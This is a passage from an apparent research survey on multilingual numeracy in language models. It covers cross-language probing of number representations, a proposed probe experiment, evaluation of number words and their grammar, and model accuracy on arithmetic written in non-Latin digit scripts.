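| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | 11–15% in the earliest layers studied, rising to 50–62% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% |

MGSM uses Hindu-Arabic digits in every language, so some of the sharing may come from the digits. But all five models received the same digits, so the digits can't explain why Gemma shared so much more than Llama.

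Bogdanov and Huang also trained autoencoders to find features that matched across languages, which made the lists look more alike in nearly every layer. They then swapped the values of shared features between languages and measured how much the model's output changed. In every layer tested, the new features were easier to interchange in both Qwen models but harder to interchange in Gemma. Representations can therefore look similar without being interchangeable, which is a reason to test numbers with interventions too.

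In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) compared parameters instead of features. For English, German, French and Hindi, they looked for the parameters that mattered for school word problems but not for general reading tasks. The four languages' sets partly overlapped, most strongly in the middle layers. The overlap was smallest between English and Hindi.

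The overlap is low partly because of how it is measured, as Shomali and colleagues point out. English had the largest set of selected parameters. If that set contained 1,000 parameters and the Hindi set contained 400, all of them also in the English set, the Jaccard similarity would still be only 0.4. When the researchers slightly increased the selected parameters, the models improved mainly by correcting arithmetic errors, so at least some of these parameters probably have to do with numbers.

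Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, trained probes on one form of text and tested them on another. They wrote examples of 18 kinds of reasoning, such as proportions and syllogisms, in English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. The probes identified the kind of reasoning correctly 33% to 60% of the time on a form they had not been trained on, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The examples contained the same names and numbers in every form, which may have helped the probes. Recognizing proportions in Chinese also doesn't require information about how large the numbers are.

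### The closest tests on numbers

No published study seems to have trained a number probe on one language or script and tested it on another. The closest is *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), which looked for the components that Llama-2-7B uses to continue a sequence such as "one two three". The model used many of the same components for two Spanish prompts, *uno dos tres* and *seis siete ocho*, as for English number words and digits. Removing just one of these components made the model fail on *uno dos tres*. The model completed too few sequences in other languages for a larger test. Continuing a sequence also requires knowing only the order of the words, not the values they represent.

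Other work compares different ways of writing numbers or arithmetic problems within one language. Yuchi and colleagues' probes did badly on a notation they hadn't been trained on. Wu and colleagues found neurons that responded similarly to digits and English number words in some model families, but not in most Qwen models. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found a small core of neurons used across symbolic sums, code and word problems. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer, and fell when the researchers included less important ones.

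Researchers have compared probes between languages for properties other than numbers. In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained separate probes in 16 languages, for example to tell true statements about cities from false ones. In one model, the weights of the German and French probes had a similarity above 0.6 to the English ones in most layers, while those for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya stayed below 0.3. But some of the probes for those three languages had accuracy close to guessing, so their weights are mostly noise.

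A better test uses the same probe on both languages, as *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) did for grammatical features. It argues that if a probe trained on one language finds a feature in another, the model has probably learned a representation of the feature that both languages share.

### An experiment with 347, ३४७ and *trois cent quarante-sept*

The same approach would work for numbers. The researcher would first ask the model to convert ३४७ and *trois cent quarante-sept* into Hindu-Arabic digits (347), as Reddy and colleagues did with digits in 20 other scripts. If the model can't read a notation, a failed probe doesn't show whether that notation shares a representation with the others.

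The researcher next collects ordinary English sentences, which Štefánik and colleagues found better for training probes than artificial sums. The sentences should make sense with any number from 100 to 999, and native speakers translate them into Hindi and French. The researcher sets aside 180 of the 900 numbers in every notation, so that a held-out number such as 347 never appears in training in any form. The researcher then trains two probes on the English sentences with Hindu-Arabic digits. The linear probe estimates a number's rough size, and the sinusoidal probe estimates its exact value.

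The researcher tests both probes, without further training, on sentences that differ from the English ones in as few ways as possible:

- Hindi and French sentences with 347, which change only the language around the number
- Hindi sentences with ३४७, which also change the script
- English sentences with "three hundred and forty-seven", which change digits to words
- French sentences with *trois cent quarante-sept*, which change both the language and the notation

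**Token count.** Llama 3 has a single token for 347. But according to Gurgurov and colleagues, its tokenizer splits Devanagari into pieces smaller than a character, so ३४७ takes several tokens. A probe trained only on single tokens might fail on ३४७ for that reason alone. The researcher can check this by also testing longer English numerals, which take several tokens too, and probing the last token of each, as *Convergent Evolution* did.

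Token count can also make a probe look better than it is, because larger numbers usually take more tokens. Using only three-digit numbers removes most of this problem for numbers written in digits. Number words still need the regression baseline described earlier, with token count as its input.

**Frequency.** Small and round numbers are common in every language, so a probe that learned frequency instead of size could appear to work across languages. The researcher needs separate frequency counts for each notation, since French writers seldom spell out a number like 347. The probe should still rank numbers correctly when they are about equally common. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* used frequency-matched numbers because earlier work showed that a number's frequency in the training text strongly predicts how accurately models reason with it.

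The researcher also trains a probe on Hindi sentences with Devanagari digits and tests it on the 180 held-out numbers. If this probe works and the probe trained on English doesn't, the hidden states contain the value in a different form than they do for English.

**Rotation.** The researcher can then test whether the two forms have the same arrangement, like the two clock faces. For each training number *n*, let *z*ₑ(*n*) be the average hidden state for English digits and *z*ₕ(*n*) the one for Devanagari digits. The rotation *Q* and the scaling factor α should make this sum as small as possible:

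Σ ‖*z*ₑ(*n*) − α*Q* *z*ₕ(*n*)‖²

A rotation of vectors with 4,096 entries has more than eight million adjustable values, enough to match 720 training numbers even if the model arranges numbers in unrelated ways in the two languages. The researcher should first reduce each set of hidden states to the 100 or so directions in which it varies most, and retrain the English probe on them. With 100 directions, the rotation has 4,950 adjustable values. As a further check, a rotation fitted to shuffled numbers should fail on held-out numbers.

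### What each result would mean

| English probe, used directly | English probe, after rotation | Probe trained on the new notation | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | One representation for both notations |
| Fails | Works | Works | The same arrangement in different directions |
| Fails | Fails | Works | Separate representations |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The value is missing or these probes can't read it, so the test can't show whether it is shared |

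The results may be mixed. If the linear probe works on ३४७ and the sinusoidal probe doesn't, the notations probably share a representation of rough size but not of exact value. If both probes work on ३४७ but not on French number words, the model may treat all digits alike and handle words separately. If the probe estimates about 7 for *trois cent quarante-sept*, the hidden state at the last token probably reflects only the final word, *sept*.

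The researcher should repeat the test at every layer, because the model may convert one notation into the other partway through. In that case, the English probe would fail on ३४७ in the early layers and work in the middle ones.

To test whether the model also uses the value, a researcher could take a prompt such as "125 + 236 =" and replace the part of the hidden state that represents 125 with the matching part for ३४७ (347) from a Hindi sentence. If the model uses one representation for both notations, its answer should change from 361 to 583. Replacing a random part of the same size should not have this effect.

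The experiment should include at least one Gemma model and one Llama model. Those families differed most in how many features they shared between languages on the MGSM problems, so a result from one might not apply to the other.

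## Testing number words and their grammar

A model that reads 97 correctly may still fail to write it in French, read *quatre-vingt-dix-sept*, or recognize that "two fifty-five hundred" is not a number word. Tests should measure these abilities separately because they can differ a lot. *NUMCoT* (2024) tested older models, including ChatGLM-6B, which converted 64% of the easiest Chinese number words into digits but only 38% of the easiest numerals into words. In English, the figures were 35% and 8%.

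### Generating the number words

Researchers usually write a language's rules as a program and let it produce the answer key. Gaim and Tesfamariam (2026), in *Tigrinya Number Verbalization*, did this for a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia with about ten million speakers. In Tigrinya, each part of a compound number takes the ending *-n*, meaning "and". Twenty is *'sra*, five is *ħamushtä*, and 25 is *'sran ħamushtän*. The numbers from 11 to 19 are an exception, so 15 is *'asärtä ħamushtä* (ten five). The word for thousand, *shħ*, takes the ending only when the number has parts on another scale:

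- 25,000 is *'sran ħamushtän shħ*
- 25,001 is *'sran ħamushtän shħn ħadän*

For 25,001, the program divides by 1,000 to get 25 and a remainder of 1. Because 25 is a compound, the program lists "twenty", "five", "thousand" and "one" as separate parts and adds *-n* to each. The published steps, followed literally, would also add *-n* to "thousand" in 25,000, which contradicts the rule. The answer key has the correct form, so the released program probably handles this case separately. An error like this in the program that writes the key would affect every number of that kind.

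PetaMem's *Lingua::* suite already provides number-word converters for 61 languages. Its developers tested it by passing numbers from one language to another for 5,000 steps, without a failure. This test can detect when two converters disagree, but not when a converter produces a number word that no speaker would use.

### Making ill-formed number words

Johnson and colleagues combined two number words into an invalid one. A finer method changes a single element of a correct sentence, so that a model can't tell the two versions apart by length or topic. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) uses this method to test, among other things, whether models know which form of a noun follows a number. In Ukrainian, "two students" is *dva studenty* but "five students" is *p'iat studentiv*. A program filled sentence templates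 with the correct forms, then replaced one form with another that had the wrong number, gender or case, producing 300 sentence pairs containing numbers.

Such programs can produce valid phrases by accident. For example, swapping two words in "two hundred and six" gives "six hundred and two", which is also valid. A phrase may also be correct in one country but not in another. For 97, French speakers in France say *quatre-vingt-dix-sept*, while those in Belgium and Switzerland say *nonante-sept*.

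Native speakers should therefore check both the correct and the ill-formed items. For the Ukrainian test, two native speakers independently rated a quarter of the pairs without seeing the key, and could mark both sentences as acceptable. The researchers treated a pair as faulty only if both raters disagreed with the key, and then removed every pair of the same type. They found four faulty pairs, all with the same choice between two near-synonyms. Neither rater objected to any of the 30 pairs they checked that contained numbers. Both raters had co-written the paper, so speakers who had not helped build the test would have been a stronger check.

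Finding suitable speakers can be difficult. O'Brien (2023), in *Numerical Commonsense Reasoning Across Languages*, first hired translators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Only 8% of the batches in Russian and in Chinese were usable, and none in Arabic. The same workers claimed to be native speakers of every language. O'Brien then interviewed and tested students and staff at the University of Edinburgh before recruiting them.

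### Choosing between two sentences

With a pair of sentences, the researcher can compare the probabilities that the model gives them. Babarytskyi and colleagues added up the logarithms of the probabilities of each sentence's tokens:

log *P*(*s*) = Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

The model passes if the correct sentence has the higher total. A sentence with more tokens tends to have a lower total, so the models were also scored on the total divided by the number of tokens. On the pairs with numbers, the 19 models averaged 84.5% without the division and 83.9% with it.

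The researchers also labelled the two sentences A and B and asked the model which was standard Ukrainian. This gave a lower score, 75.6%, which was uninformative for many models. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and counted how often the model picked the same sentence both times. Picking letters at random would give about 50%. Ten of the models picked the same sentence less than 5% of the time, so they nearly always gave the same letter in both orders. One 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had the third-highest score in the study when asked directly, but it picked the same sentence in both orders for only 19% of pairs.

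Outside researchers often can't get probabilities from commercial models, so they have to ask the model to choose between two options. They should at least ask with the options in both orders and report how often the answers agree.

Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had the lowest score by probability on the pairs with numbers, 59%. The highest, about 99%, came from a version of Gemma 3 trained further on Ukrainian text. The two sentences in each pair named the same number, so these scores measure grammar and not whether the model knows how large the number is.

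### Marking a written number word

Gaim and Tesfamariam gave six commercial models 100 Tigrinya items, half of them ordinary numbers and the rest dates, times, prices, ordinals and telephone numbers. They scored the answers by exact match.

| Model | Ordinary numbers (of 50) | All items (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 20 |
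| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5 Mini's score shows little about how well it knows Tigrinya, because it ran out of tokens on most items before finishing. The other models left digits in their answers, misspelled words, borrowed words from the related language Amharic, or left out the ending *-n*.

Errors in a number's value are more serious than errors in its grammatical form. A listener will still understand 25 if its endings are missing, but will get the wrong number if the model says 52. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues make the same distinction for Russian in *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*. They note that a number word with the wrong case ending sounds unnatural but is usually still usable, while one with the wrong value is not. A test should therefore score value and form separately. Exact match combines them, so the table doesn't show how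 often the models got the value wrong.

The Tigrinya key also seems too strict in places. Speakers can say either "hundred" or "one hundred" at the start of a number such as 103, and the key lists both. But for 147 it lists only the version without "one", and for "147th" only the version with it. A model that always used "one hundred" would be marked wrong on 147 and right on "147th", so the scores are probably a little too low.

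### Keeping memorised answers out of the test

A model can also score well from memory. The number words of most languages are on the web, often with tables of examples. Testing larger numbers helps, since few texts spell out 734,518, but the model may also have been trained on a description of the rules. The studies below use three common methods to avoid this: replacing the words of a real language with invented ones, inventing a whole language, and using unpublished questions.

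### Six invented languages and a faulty key

In *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting*, published a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Sproat (2022) set the challenge of building a neural network that could do text normalization without hand-written rules. Text normalization means turning numerals, dates and abbreviations into the words a person would say aloud. The network also had to make no "unrecoverable errors", which are misreadings a listener can't detect, such as "ten thousand" for 100,000. Sproat argued that more training data would not be enough, because networks trained on thousands of examples still misread an occasional number.

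Li and Sproat revisited the number-word part of the challenge. Their six languages share a basic vocabulary but differ in how they express numbers such as 2022. In the examples for 2022, 2 is *kei* when it multiplies another number and *sei* otherwise.

| Language | 2022 | Word by word |
|---|---|---|
| Neoferulian | *kei kero kei fotik sei* | two thousand two ten two |
| Ferulian | *kei kero keifti sei* | two thousand twenty two |
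| Continental Ferulian | *kei kero sei pa keifti* | two thousand two and twenty |
| Archiferulian | *kei kero keifti ssei* | two thousand twenty two, with a changed first sound in the last word |
| Lurefian | *kero kei keifti sei* | thousand two twenty two |
| Archilurefian | *kero kei sei pa keifti* | thousand two two and twenty |

The few dozen examples for each language are about as many as a learner would find on a web page about its number system. Li and Sproat did not give the model the answers to the 500 test numbers and told it not to search the web.

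Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly and Claude Opus 4.8 made no errors in the first four languages. Its supposed errors in Lurefian and Archilurefian are a good example of how a wrong answer key can make a model look bad. Only "one" was meant to come before "thousand", but the key had every multiplier starting with the digit 1 there. For 163,080, the results were:

| | Words | Word by word |
|---|---|---|
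| Answer key | *eti molot chelfti vido kero telfti* | one hundred sixty three thousand eighty |
| Opus 4.8 | *kero eti molot chelfti vido telfti* | thousand one hundred sixty three eighty |

The fault affects multipliers from 10 to 19 and from 100 to 199, which make up 110 of the 999 possible multipliers. It therefore affects about 11% of the numbers below a million, or about 55 of the 500 in the test. A model that followed the intended rule perfectly would have scored about 89%, and anyone who saw only that score would have concluded that Opus 4.8 had trouble with unusual word order.

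Li and Sproat found the fault by looking at the wrong answers, which all involved such multipliers. When a strong model fails only on one narrow kind of item, the researcher should check the answer key before concluding that the model is wrong.

They count Opus 4.8's performance as perfect because, as far as they know, no real language treats multipliers this way. That judgment is reasonable but disputable. Li and Sproat had accidentally left out 100,000, 100,001 and 200,000, but the examples still included 10,000. If the faulty program also produced that example, it had "ten" before "thousand", contrary to the intended rule. The examples would then have fit several rules and would not have determined the answer for 163,080.

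The result also covers only part of Sproat's challenge. He had suggested Russian as a good test because a reader has to choose a number word's case from the rest of the sentence, but the invented languages had no sentences around the numbers. Only the answers that the model gave by reasoning alone bear on his demand for a purely neural solution, since in the other condition it wrote ordinary rules in code.

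Li and Sproat say that the problem is solved within these limits, but they object to the model's size and the amount of training data. A child learns to count with one language and a modest amount of practice, whereas they assume that Opus 4.8 has trillions of parameters and learned from trillions of tokens in many languages, including descriptions of number systems. They want future methods to need much less of both.

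Children also find this task hard. Sproat's 2022 article cites a study in which 69% of French sixth-graders could not write a long number word, such as the French for "seventeen million two thousand and fifty-eight", in digits. People also need explicit teaching to reach that level, so the gap between children and models is smaller than the number of examples each needs would suggest.

### Ten puzzles from linguistics olympiads

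Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the harder skill of working out a number system from a few clues when the words don't show how their parts combine. Their ten puzzles covered number systems with five different bases.

| Base | Languages |
|---|---|
| 5 | Gumatj, Waorani |
| 6 | Ndom, Ngkolmpu |
| 8 | Northern Pame |
| 20 | Drehu, Georgian, Yoruba, Yup'ik |
| 24 | Umbu-Ungu |

The puzzle about Drehu, a language of New Caledonia, gives ten number words and their ten values in a different order, and asks which belongs to which. One of the words is *lueatr nge luako*, which is 52, and another is *lueatr nge luepi*, which is 50. *Lue* means two and *-atr* multiplies by twenty, so both begin with 40. But *-ko* adds ten to the two, and *-pi* multiplies the two by five:

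- *lueatr nge luako* = 2 × 20 + (2 + 10) = 52
- *lueatr nge luepi* = 2 × 20 + (2 × 5) = 50

The words don't show that one ending means addition and the other multiplication, so the solver has to try both operations and see which fits the other clues.

The puzzles given to the models used made-up words for the meaningful parts, such as *pagig* for the twenty. The researchers wrote each puzzle without signs, with the usual + and ×, and with Greek letters or invented words instead of those signs. They ran each version five times on OpenAI's o1-mini and on a small DeepSeek model.

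Only the usual signs for the operations reliably helped. When the numbers were written as invented words, o1-mini did worse if each operation was also marked by an invented word than if it was left unmarked, and the invented operation words didn't help the DeepSeek model. The models therefore had to be told which operation was used, not just where it occurred, but a solver is supposed to work out the operation.

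GPT-4o and o1-mini solved very simple puzzles in every base from 4 to 19 except 10, so the base was not the obstacle. Naming the language helped o1-mini when the signs were missing but tended to hurt its performance when they were present, perhaps because the model then stopped treating the puzzle as plain arithmetic.

The experiment is small, and one of its puzzles may have had no single answer. The paper's Drehu example has three clues, and its question contains a word that appears in none of them. The models may, however, have received more clues than the paper prints.

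### Why the two results can both be right

The studies by Li and Sproat and by Bhattacharya and colleagues differ in at least three ways that could explain their opposite results.

Li and Sproat's model could read most of the words of an invented language directly from the examples, and it then wrote number words. The puzzle solvers had to work out both the small numbers and the operations from a few large numbers, and they mostly had to find a value.

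The models also differ in age, since OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024 and Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The prompts differed too, since Bhattacharya and colleagues told the models to output only the answer, whereas Li and Sproat's model could work at length. The answer-only instruction probably matters less for o1-mini, which reasons before it replies.

Newer evidence suggests that performance depends a good deal on the model. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) gave models the five problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published, and members of the official jury marked the answers as they would a contestant's. Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal, while open models scored far lower. Some of the strongest models may have known a little about the languages, but Sánchez and colleagues found that this didn't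 help them significantly.

However, none of the five problems was about a number system. Giving Opus 4.8 the ten puzzles with and without the signs would settle the question. If it solved both versions equally well, the difficulty would have been specific to the models of 2024.

### When the grammar gives away the number

Some tests hide the number word in a sentence and ask the model to fill it in. *Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early English test of this kind, NumerSense, with items such as "A bird usually has ___ legs." The answer is one of twelve words, from "no" and "zero" to "ten". The sentences came from a collection of everyday facts. Graduate students corrected them and kept only those that every checker accepted, which left 1,131 test sentences. Adding versions with an extra adjective, such as "round" before "wheels", brought the test set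 to 3,145. Another 10,492 sentences were for training.

The best model, a RoBERTa trained further on those sentences, got 54% of the basic ones right. People got 90% from memory and 96% when they could look things up. The model's score fell to 47.5% on the full set with the adjectives. Lin and colleagues also put 1,000 random words into "a ___ usually has ___ legs" and asked for the number. BERT favoured "four" whatever the animal or object was, so it had learned which number usually comes before "legs" more than how many legs a bird has.

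These results are for models from 2020, and the test measures knowledge of everyday facts more than numeracy. Its extension to other languages shows a problem that can affect any test that uses number words in sentences.

O'Brien translated it into Chinese, Russian and Arabic, with about 22,000 sentences in all, and tested multilingual models of the time. The large version of XLM-RoBERTa did best, after further training. The test has 1,500 sentences in each language, and a model that always answered "three" would be right about 27% of the time.

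| Language | Accuracy | Items with an answer from five to ten where the model chose two, three or four |
|---|---|---|
| English | 48.5% | 41% |
| Chinese | 43.7% | 31% |
| Russian | 48.4% | 18% |
| Arabic | 40.1% | 53% |

The last column comes from adding up O'Brien's counts of each wrong answer, and it suggests that the noun endings matter. In Russian, "one student" is *odin student*, "two students" is *dva studenta*, and "five students" is *pyat' studentov*. Two, three and four take the second ending, and zero and five to ten take the third. If the number is hidden but *studentov* is visible, the answer can't be two, three or four.

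The Russian model rarely made that mistake and the English model often did, as one would expect if the Russian model used the ending. The Chinese figure is also lower than the English one, although Chinese nouns have no such endings, so part of the difference must have another cause. O'Brien found more direct but weaker evidence in one sentence, "bicycles have two wheels". After further training, a smaller version of the model gave more weight to the ending of "wheels" when processing "two".

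A program that used only the noun's ending, always guessing the most common number for each of the three endings, would get up to 42% of the Russian test right without knowing anything about the things being counted. The real figure is lower because in some Russian cases the noun has the same ending after two as after five. Still, the best model's score of 48.4% is close enough to this baseline to be weak evidence of knowledge about numbers of things. English has a milder form of the same cue, since "legs" rules out "one".

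Arabic causes the opposite problem. It has a special ending for exactly two of something, and speakers usually leave out the word "two" when they use it, so the Arabic for "A cat has two eyes" has no number word to hide. Many translations therefore didn't fit the format. O'Brien kept only test sentences that worked in every language, so "two" is the answer to just 26 of the 1,500 questions in the English version too. Arabic nouns have the same plural from three to ten, so the ending gives little help with the remaining numbers.

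The number words themselves also change form in Arabic. XLM-RoBERTa chose the right number 40.1% of the time, and the right number in the right form 34.4% of the time. mT5, another multilingual model, chose the right number about as often (39.7%), but the right number in the right form only 18.1% of the time.

A test of grammar, such as the Ukrainian one, should measure how the model handles endings, but in a test of quantities the ending must not provide a clue to the answer. A researcher can limit the possible answers to numbers that take the same ending, such as five to ten in Russian, or rewrite the sentence so that the noun is in a case where the endings don't differ. When neither is practical, the researcher should report the model's score next to that of a program that is given only the ending.

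## Testing digits in other scripts and formats

A Hindi writer can replace the digits of 1729 one by one to get १७२९. The places stay in the same order, so a reader only needs to know ten characters, without any grammar or hidden arithmetic. Changing the punctuation, for example from 1,729.5 to 1.729,5, keeps even the digits the same. If a model's accuracy falls after either change, the arithmetic can't be the reason.

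Reddy and colleagues varied both script and format using a single set of problems. They generated 500 problems in Hindu-Arabic digits, 125 for each of the four basic operations. They dropped 109 because every model had failed on very large numbers in a trial run, and another 55 because they didn't fit cleanly into the number formats being compared. The remaining 336 use whole numbers and decimals of one to eight digits.

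They rewrote each problem in 20 other numeral scripts and, in a separate experiment, in six formats. For many scripts they found no standard signs for the operations, so they used words such as "plus". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well with words and signs when the digits were Hindu-Arabic. The nine models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and five small models with four to eight billion parameters.

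The Chinese problems are an exception to the design because they use number words. For example, 3,826,995 becomes 三百八十二万六千九百九十五, which spells out the hundreds, thousands and ten-thousands. The Chinese scores therefore measure something harder than a change of digits.

### Reading the digits

Before testing the models on arithmetic, Reddy and colleagues gave them two easier tasks. The models had to name the script of 30 problems in each of the 21 scripts, and convert 30 numbers from each of the 20 scripts other than Hindu-Arabic into Hindu-Arabic digits.

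| Average accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the script | 96% | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Converting the number | 92% | 89% | 89% | 77% |

Llama's 77% looks slightly too low, because its scores on the 20 scripts average 82%. Most of its errors came from a few scripts. It recognized Adlam and Myanmar digits every time but never converted them correctly. Claude was almost perfect except on Osmanya, a script for Somali, which it named correctly 7% of the time. Several models mistook Osmanya for Osage, an unrelated North American script whose name starts the same way.

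Scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.70, and Reddy and colleagues concluded from this that most conversion errors begin with a failure to recognize the script. This evidence is doubtful because Llama 3.1 8B has exactly the same score on both tasks in all 20 scripts, which would be extremely unlikely if the two sets of scores were independent.

That model converted 62% of the numbers. Gemma 3 4B converted 33%, and the other three small models converted 4% or less, so the rest of the study focuses on the large models.

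### Calculating and writing the answer

The large models could read most of the scripts, but they were much worse at calculating in them. Their accuracy on the 336 problems fell by about 66% to 87% on average when the digits were not Hindu-Arabic, and Gemini did worst.

The instructions required the model to give only the answer, in the same script as the question, and the scoring used exact match. For ४७ plus ३६, a model that replied 83 instead of ८३ would have got no credit. The drop therefore includes failures to write the script or follow the instructions, which the paper does not separate from failures to read or calculate.

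Models can switch digit scripts in their answers. *KhatianDoc* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali land records, asked models to copy out documents, with Bengali digits in both the prompt and the answer key. GPT-4o Mini replied in Hindu-Arabic digits on 97 of 107 documents, and exact-match scoring marked those numbers wrong even when their values were right. Models can also switch to Bengali digits. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that Gemma 27B's score on word problems translated into Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2% when its Bengali digits were converted to Hindu-Arabic ones before marking.

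A test can separate reading from writing by varying the script of the question and of the answer independently.

| Question | Answer wanted | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 47 + 36 | 83 | Calculate |
| ४७ + ३६ | 83 | Read Devanagari and calculate |
| 47 + 36 | ८३ | Calculate and write Devanagari |
| ४७ + ३६ | ८३ | Read, calculate and write |

Reddy and colleagues used only the top and bottom rows. The marking program should record the value and the script separately. This is easy for scripts like Devanagari, because the program can replace each digit with its Hindu-Arabic equivalent and then compare the values.

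### From coefficients to odds

To find out what made problems harder, Reddy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability *p* of a right answer:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · digits + *b*₂ · tokens per digit + operation + script + prompt + model + problem

*p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of a right answer. A model that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1. Every term adds to the logarithm of the odds, so a coefficient *b* multiplies the odds by *e*ᵇ. The last two terms account for some models being better than others and some problems being easier. Without them, the regression would treat thousands of answers to the same 336 problems as independent and make the results look more certain than they are.

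The coefficient for Devanagari is −1.995, so writing the numbers in Devanagari instead of Hindu-Arabic digits multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.14 (*e* to the power −1.995). Odds of 9 to 1 would become about 1.2 to 1, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 55%.

The table gives the same calculation for all 15 scripts in the regression. It also shows how common each script's digits are in training text, which Reddy and colleagues estimated from 500,000 documents in each of four large collections.

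| Script | Share of digits in training text | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 90% accuracy becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu-Arabic | 72.4% | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| Perso-Arabic | 12.2% | −1.287 | 0.28 | 71% |
| Devanagari | 9.1% | −1.995 | 0.14 | 55% |
| Bengali | 1.4% | −2.189 | 0.11 | 50% |
| Khmer | 0.7% | −2.010 | 0.13 | 55% |
| Gujarati | 0.5% | −2.692 | 0.07 | 38% |
| Oriya | 0.5% | −2.630 | 0.07 | 39% |
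| Malayalam | 0.4% | −3.118 | 0.04 | 28% |
| Myanmar | 0.4% | −2.335 | 0.10 | 47% |
| Telugu | 0.4% | −2.794 | 0.06 | 36% |
| Thai | 0.4% | −2.233 | 0.11 | 49% |
| Chinese | 0.3% | −3.544 | 0.03 | 21% |
| Kannada | 0.2% | −2.020 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Tamil | 0.1% | −3.406 | 0.03 | 23% |
| Lao | 0.002% | −2.747 | 0.06 | 37% |
| Ol Chiki | 0.0006% | −3.090 | 0.05 | 29% |

These figures understate the problem because the regression covers only three models and the easier scripts. Reddy and colleagues left out Gemini because it got so few answers right, and they left out five scripts on which the models often scored zero (Adlam, Balinese, Javanese, N'Ko and Osmanya).

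The most common scripts have the smallest penalties, as one would expect if models learn digits from examples in training. But the pattern is weaker among scripts rarer than Devanagari. Kannada digits are about 45 times rarer than Devanagari ones and have almost the same coefficient, while Malayalam does much worse than Thai with the same share. The shares are also only a rough guide to these models' training text, which the developers of Claude and GPT-4o don't publish.

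The shares may change as developers generate more text in other languages. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a translation program instructed to use native digits in ordinary prose and Hindu-Arabic digits in code, equations and web addresses. The program sometimes put native digits in code. Deleting a closing instruction that stressed native Hindi digits cut violations from 1,012 to 607 without reducing the use of native digits in prose.

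### Tokens per digit and the digit table

Each additional token per digit has a coefficient of −0.198, which multiplies the odds by 0.82. GPT-4o splits 1729 into two tokens, or half a token per digit. A tokenizer with no entry for a Devanagari digit must use the digit's three UTF-8 bytes instead, so १७२९ could take 12 tokens, or three per digit.

Going from half a token to three tokens per digit would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 0.61, which lowers an accuracy of 90% to 85%. The Devanagari coefficient lowers accuracy further, and by much more. Splitting digits into many tokens therefore makes calculation harder, but it explains only a small part of the loss. The regression can't separate the two effects perfectly, because the number of tokens per digit depends largely on the script.

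Reddy and colleagues also tried to recover the loss by changing the prompt. Telling the model the name of the script made no noticeable difference. Other changes did help:

| Change to the prompt | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| The operation, such as "plus", in a language that uses the script | 0.369 | 1.45 |
| The whole question in that language | 0.238 | 1.27 |
| The whole question in that language, with a table of digits | 0.581 | 1.79 |

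The table lists each character beside its Hindu-Arabic equivalent (०:0, १:1, २:2 and so on). A model can use it to look up each digit, calculate in the digits it has seen most, and look up the characters for the answer. The large models could already convert most scripts when asked only to convert, so the table probably helped them more by showing both sets of digits while they calculated than by teaching them the digits.

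Reddy and colleagues write that such prompts can greatly narrow the gap, but the regression suggests a smaller gain. If accuracy had fallen from 90% to 55% in Devanagari, the table would raise it to about 69%. The regression assumes that the table helps equally in every script, so the gain may be larger in some scripts.

The paper's Chinese table also mistakenly gives 亿 as 100,000 instead of 100,000,000. No number in the questions is long enough to need 亿, but the product of two of them can be.

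### Two sets of digits in Arabic

Arabic writers use both Hindu-Arabic digits and the Eastern Arabic digits ٠١٢٣٤٥٦٧٨٩. *ArabicNumBench* (Alhumud, Alhammadi and Khan, 2026) tested 71 models on 210 number-reading tasks, using four kinds of prompt. Of the tasks, 35 had Eastern digits alone, 35 had Hindu-Arabic digits alone, and 35 each had addresses, dates, quantities and prices.

| Prompt | Average accuracy | Median | Lowest model | Highest model |
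|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 28.76% | 26.19% | 0.00% | 92.38% |
| Question and "think step by step" | 29.65% | 26.67% | 6.67% | 89.52% |
| Three examples | 74.45% | 85.24% | 17.62% | 99.05% |
| Three examples with reasoning | 80.06% | 91.90% | 3.81% | 99.05% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 14.29% to 99.05%, depending on the model and the prompt, but its tables include results as low as zero.

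The scores depended more on the prompt than one would expect if they measured how well models read digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 28.57% with the question only, 99.05% with three examples, and 30.48% when the examples included reasoning. It could read nearly every number after three examples, so its low score with the longer examples was not caused by an inability to read the digits. Three quite different models (Gemma 2 27B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 235B) all scored exactly 26.67% (56 of 210 tasks) with the question only.

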